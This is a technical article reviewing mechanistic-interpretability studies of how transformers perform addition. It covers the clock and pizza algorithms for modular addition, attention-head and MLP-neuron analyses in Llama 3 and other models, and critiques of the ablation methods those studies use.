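$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb = -0.87\times 0+0.50\times 1=0.50$$

The point (0.87, 0.50) is at 30°, which is the position of 1. Each possible answer c then gets a score of cos w(a+b−c). The score is 1 for the correct answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 0 and 2, and −1 for 7 on the opposite side.

With a larger modulus, the neighbours score almost as high as the right answer. Zhong and colleagues use p = 59, where the neighbours would score 0.994 on a single circle with k = 1. Their networks use several circles with different values of k. On a circle with k = 17, the neighbours are 104° away and score −0.24, so adding the scores from several circles separates the candidates.

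### Averaging instead of multiplying

The identities require the network to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. An attention head can do this if its attention weights depend on one number and the value vectors they multiply depend on the other. Zhong and colleagues prevented this by training a one-layer transformer with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight whatever the numbers are. The network still learned the task, using what they call the pizza algorithm.

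It starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two numbers. On the 12-hour clock, this gives:

| Sum | Angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 | 1 |
| 6 + 7 | 180° and 210° | 195° | 0.97 | 1 |
| 10 + 4 | 300° and 120° | none | 0 | 2 |
| 9 + 3 | 270° and 90° | none | 0 | 0 |

The midpoints for 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 lie on one line through the centre, on opposite sides. Each answer has its own line, and the points nearest to it form two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza. Doubling the direction removes the difference between the two sides, since 2 × 15° = 30° and 2 × 195° = 390°, which is also 30°. An MLP can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for answer c is then approximately

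$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the network less certain when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. When they are exactly opposite, as in 10 + 4 and 9 + 3, the midpoint is at the centre and contains no information about the sum. Other circles compensate, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

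Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the network with constant attention. When they kept only one of its circles, accuracy was 32.8% and fell to zero for some differences between the two numbers. With three circles, it was 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

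They then varied the attention gradually by replacing each attention matrix M with

$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J$$

where J contains only ones and α is the attention rate. At α = 1 the attention is fully learned, and at α = 0 it is constant. Low rates mostly led to networks classified as pizzas and high rates to clocks, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a higher rate to become clocks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but does less for attention, whose weights remain single numbers.

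Only 34% of the one-layer networks in this experiment had circular embeddings, and for networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. In the rest, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out those networks' algorithms in detail.

### What the attention map could have told us

In the constant-attention network, the attention map was fixed before training and is the same for every sum. It shows that both numbers reach the position that makes the prediction. Because the attention weights are constant, the head can only add a vector for a to a vector for b, so any multiplication must happen later. The map does not show the circles, their frequencies or the doubling of angles.

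A map with learned weights could reveal slightly more if we looked at how the weights change with the input numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weight on b is 0.5 + 0.3 cos wa. Plotting this weight against a would show a wave and suggest that the head helps to multiply. The mean attention map would hide the wave, because the weight averages 0.5 over all values of a.

An attention map may not even show whether a network is adding or multiplying. Modular multiplication becomes addition of exponents if we write each number as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, so 2 × 4 = 3⁶ = 1. Earlier researchers had reported that networks use all frequencies for multiplication and only a few for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this difference to the basis those researchers used to describe the numbers, rather than to a different algorithm.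 Either operation could therefore have a map in which the last position attends to both numbers. The addition step in the network of Exoo and colleagues, which looks up variables before adding, could have the same map.

### Do the clock and the pizza really differ?

Researchers disagree about where a clock network multiplies. Zhong and colleagues say it happens in attention, while *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the MLP as multiplying its inputs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures, and found sines and cosines of the separate numbers in the attention layer and their products in the MLP. That network has a different architecture, so the result doesn't settle the question for the transformers above.

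*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network do the same thing at a more general level. With p = 59, the response of a neuron of frequency 15 repeats about every 59/15 ≈ 3.9 numbers, so if it responds strongly to a, it also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4. Its response therefore roughly indicates the remainder after division by 4. Groups of neurons with other frequencies supply other approximate remainders, and together these identify the answer. The Chinese remainder theorem is the exact version of this idea. For example, a number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4 must be 10.

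A more direct comparison comes from Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They model the input to each first-layer MLP neuron as

$$\cos(wa+\varphi_L)+\cos(wb+\varphi_R)$$

and prove that the two phases determine the shape formed by all the inputs of one frequency. If the phases are equal, the shape is the flat disc of the pizza algorithm. If they are independent, it is a torus, the surface of a ring. A clock, where every sum is already a point on a circle before the MLP, can't occur under these assumptions.

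The trained networks matched the disc, whether their attention was constant or learned. Two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, even in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The same held across hundreds of networks trained from different starting points, and the phases had almost the same distribution for both kinds of attention. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side, without attention, formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

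This is strong evidence that learned attention mostly averages the two numbers in these networks, just as constant attention does. But it only concerns the MLP's input, and Zhong and colleagues also compared outputs. On their measure of how little the correct answer's score depends on a − b, the constant-attention network had 0.17 and the learned-attention network 0.85. Networks can therefore start from the same disc and still process it differently.

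### How number tokens remove the digit bands

Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 1,000, while Qwen and Gemma split numbers into digits (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025, *All for One*). In Llama 3, 226+68= therefore becomes four tokens, apart from the start token. The model's attention pattern has two squares in one row, where a digit-by-digit adder's has two diagonal bands. Attention cannot separate the digit columns or the carry because they are inside the tokens.

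Longer numbers are split over several tokens, but the diagonal bands may still not appear. Suppose a tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so that 54321+77779=132100 becomes 543 21 + 777 79 = 132 100, and the operand tokens no longer line up with the answer tokens by place value. Predicting the final 100 requires 21 and 79 for the last two digits, and also 543 and 777, because their last digits belong to the hundreds column. Predicting 132 requires 543 and 777, and in general also 21 and 79, because they can affect the carry. Each answer token depends on all four operand tokens, so the dependencies form a solid block instead of a diagonal.

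The bands can reappear when a large model reads single digits. Kruthoff looked for them in three 7-billion-parameter models, using 1,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. Alpaca answered 33% correctly, Llemma 87% and Zephyr 85%. Each model had between 164 and 239 heads with at least a partial staircase.

Kruthoff then removed pairs of heads, chosen from the eight that showed staircases most often:

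| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy without the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 33% | 17% |
| Llemma 7B | 87% | 30% |
| Zephyr 7B | 85% | 34% or 35% (two different pairs) |

The models still wrote answers in the usual form, so the removal didn't simply stop them from responding. From around layer 15, Llemma's hidden states first separated the columns that add up to 10 or more, and later the digits that need a carry, as in the small adders.

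Kruthoff calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right. If removing one pair had no effect, Kruthoff tried another, so the reported pairs were partly selected for their effect. There is also no comparison with pairs that lack a staircase. The experiment shows that some heads with bands matter for addition, but not that they carry out the small networks' algorithm.

### One head per number, and many rules in the MLPs

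For problems with two numbers, Nikankin and colleagues averaged attention maps over prompts and found three heads in Llama3-8B with clear patterns. From the equals sign, head 16.21 (head 21 in layer 16) attends to the first number, head 15.13 to the second and head 2.2 to the operator.

They also tested whether these heads copy more than the token they attend to. For each head, they blocked all earlier attention into that token's position, so its vector could contain nothing about the rest of the problem. Performance did not change. The heads therefore copy the separate inputs of the calculation, rather than an intermediate result stored at one of the numbers.

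Llama3-8B needs few attention heads for arithmetic. With its MLPs intact and all but six heads replaced by their averages, the model kept about 97% of its performance on addition, subtraction and division, measured by the score of the correct answer. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 90%. A linear probe could find the answer reliably only at the equals sign, from layer 16 onwards, which suggests that the MLPs in the second half of the model compute it.

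In those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high performance. Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to even operands, to numbers with a certain last digit, or to two equal operands. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule.

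Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". For 226−68=, the rule for results between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates. Suppose another rule favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three. In the model, each rule only slightly raises the scores of matching numbers, and the number with the highest total score becomes the answer, so no single neuron has to identify it.

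Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The remaining accuracy makes sense if several rules support each answer. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of applicable rules does not explain the errors. However, those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

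These rules overlap with the rotation method, since a neuron that responds to all numbers that share a remainder is periodic. Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic features that others have found in language models as only part of the mechanism. They also warn that models with single-digit tokens might work differently.

### The sum happens at the last token

To add three numbers, a model could add the first two at the second number's position and add the third later. Mamidanna and colleagues tested whether Llama-3-8B needs such intermediate steps for sums like 42+20+15. They replaced each token's vector after the first 15 of 32 layers with its average over prompts that contained the same token but different other numbers. The vector for the 20 could still encode the number's value and that it belongs to a sum, but nothing about the 42.

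Over the next two layers, only the last token could attend to the others. After that, it could attend only to itself and the start token. The model still correctly answered 99.5% of the problems it had solved before. The model therefore doesn't need to combine numbers at earlier positions, although the intact model may sometimes do so.

In the two transfer layers, five of the 64 heads were enough for 95.5% accuracy on sums of three numbers. The attention maps clearly show the fetching, with head 16.21 attending to the first number, head 15.13 to the second and head 15.3 to the third. The first two are the same heads that Nikankin and colleagues found in two-number problems. Some of the other important heads attend mostly to the start token, so a search for heads that attend to numbers would have missed them.

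The maps are even less helpful in later layers. Mamidanna and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to each head's output to see which token it favoured. Only heads 26.3 and 28.18 consistently favoured the correct answer, yet both attend mainly to the start token, as is usual with an attention sink. That token comes before the numbers, so it contains no information about them. In these layers of the restricted model, the last token could attend only to itself and the start token, and the two heads behaved almost the same way. The answer must therefore come through the smaller weight on the last token itself, whose vector already encodes it.

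*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also reports heads with the same labels. Removing either head left accuracy at 100%, so the correct answer in a head's output can be a copy of a result available elsewhere. The large weight in the head's attention map is on the wrong token.

The success of the route Mamidanna and colleagues isolated also depends on how a problem is worded. The route preserved every correct answer for prompts such as "The sum of A and B is", but almost none when the same addition appeared in a story about cookies or a line of Python. The full model solved nearly all of those problems, so it must use additional components for them.

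### What a copying head passes on

A head that attends to the 36 in 36+62= could copy the whole number or only some of its properties. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined this in Llama-3.1-8B by training a replacement for each attention layer, with about 32,000 very simple heads instead of 32 ordinary ones. Each simple head can write in only one direction of the residual stream, and at most 128 of them are active at any token.

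For 36+62=, three simple heads carry the first number to the equals sign:

- one responds to numbers from 27 to 43
- one responds to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6
- one responds to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8

Only 36 fits all three descriptions. Three other heads identify 62 in the same way. So attention already delivers the numbers as a set of overlapping properties, much like those Nikankin and colleagues found in the neurons. An ordinary attention map would show a single strong weight on the 36.

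The simple heads belong to a model trained to imitate Llama's attention, so they may not exactly match the parts of Llama itself. Groups of these heads also share query and key weights, so the decomposition is better at separating what they copy than where they attend.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, traced the numbers through an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B. They converted the last token's vector into a prediction after each attention layer and each MLP. One of the operands often became the top prediction after an attention layer, but neither operand did after an MLP. For larger sums, the correct result became the top prediction only at the end of the model. They also swapped the attention outputs between two problems, which confirmed that attention in the early to middle layers carries the numbers and the operator to the last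 position.

In 64% of sums, one operand appeared as a top prediction and the other did not. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model treats the visible operand as an argument and gradually transforms the other into the result. But their method only detects information stored in the form the model uses for output. A number that arrives as a range and a last digit could be fully present without becoming the top prediction, so an operand's absence from the top predictions is weak evidence that the model is transforming it.

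### Checking a result against a target

Attention can perform more of the computation when the task is to recognise a number. *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown* examines a model trained on the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 11, 5 and 68 and a target of 62, the model tries several calculations. After each one, it writes either that the result is not 62 or that "this works".

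Just after the model writes 68 − 11 + 5 = 62, several heads attend to earlier occurrences of 62. Attention can match these tokens directly, as it does with variable names. The attention map therefore suggests how the model checks its result, but it doesn't show how the model calculated 62.

The author switched off the output of 29 such heads. The model still wrote 62, but then wrote that this was "not 62 − 11 + 5" and kept searching. MLP neurons that promote words such as "success" also stopped responding. This fits the idea that the heads pass a match signal to the MLPs. However, the author picked the heads by eye, and the post covers only one problem and doesn't test the effect of switching off 29 other heads. Removing that many could disrupt the model for unrelated reasons.

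### Why large models look different

The digit bands of small adders are missing from most of these studies, possibly because large models learn from different data and number formats. The reason may instead be that each head in a large model performs several functions, which makes its attention map unreadable.

Networks trained only on modular addition are small, but their attention maps reveal no more about the algorithm than Llama 3's do. In both cases, each number is one token. Kruthoff's models are large, but they read numbers digit by digit, and their attention maps show staircases. The staircases therefore seem to depend more on the number format than on the size of the model. The training data probably matters too. A small addition network is trained on one layout millions of times, while a language model is trained on sums in many wordings, and Llama 3 needs more than one mechanism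 to handle them.

The best evidence that heads can have several functions comes from He and colleagues. About a quarter of their simple heads correspond to work that several ordinary heads share, and they cite an attempt to interpret GPT-2's heads that failed for more than 90% of them. Multiple functions could explain why so many maps look diffuse, but they don't explain heads 16.21 and 15.13, whose maps are readable for short sums. Those heads may have other functions in other texts, but a test with a single type of prompt can't reveal them.

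The number format is the better explanation for the missing bands, but these studies never vary it alone. A test could give Llama 3 the same sums with a space between digits, which should make it process each digit separately. If the bands then appeared, the format would explain their earlier absence. A result without bands would be harder to interpret, because the model may have learned addition on whole numbers and have no procedure for separate digits.
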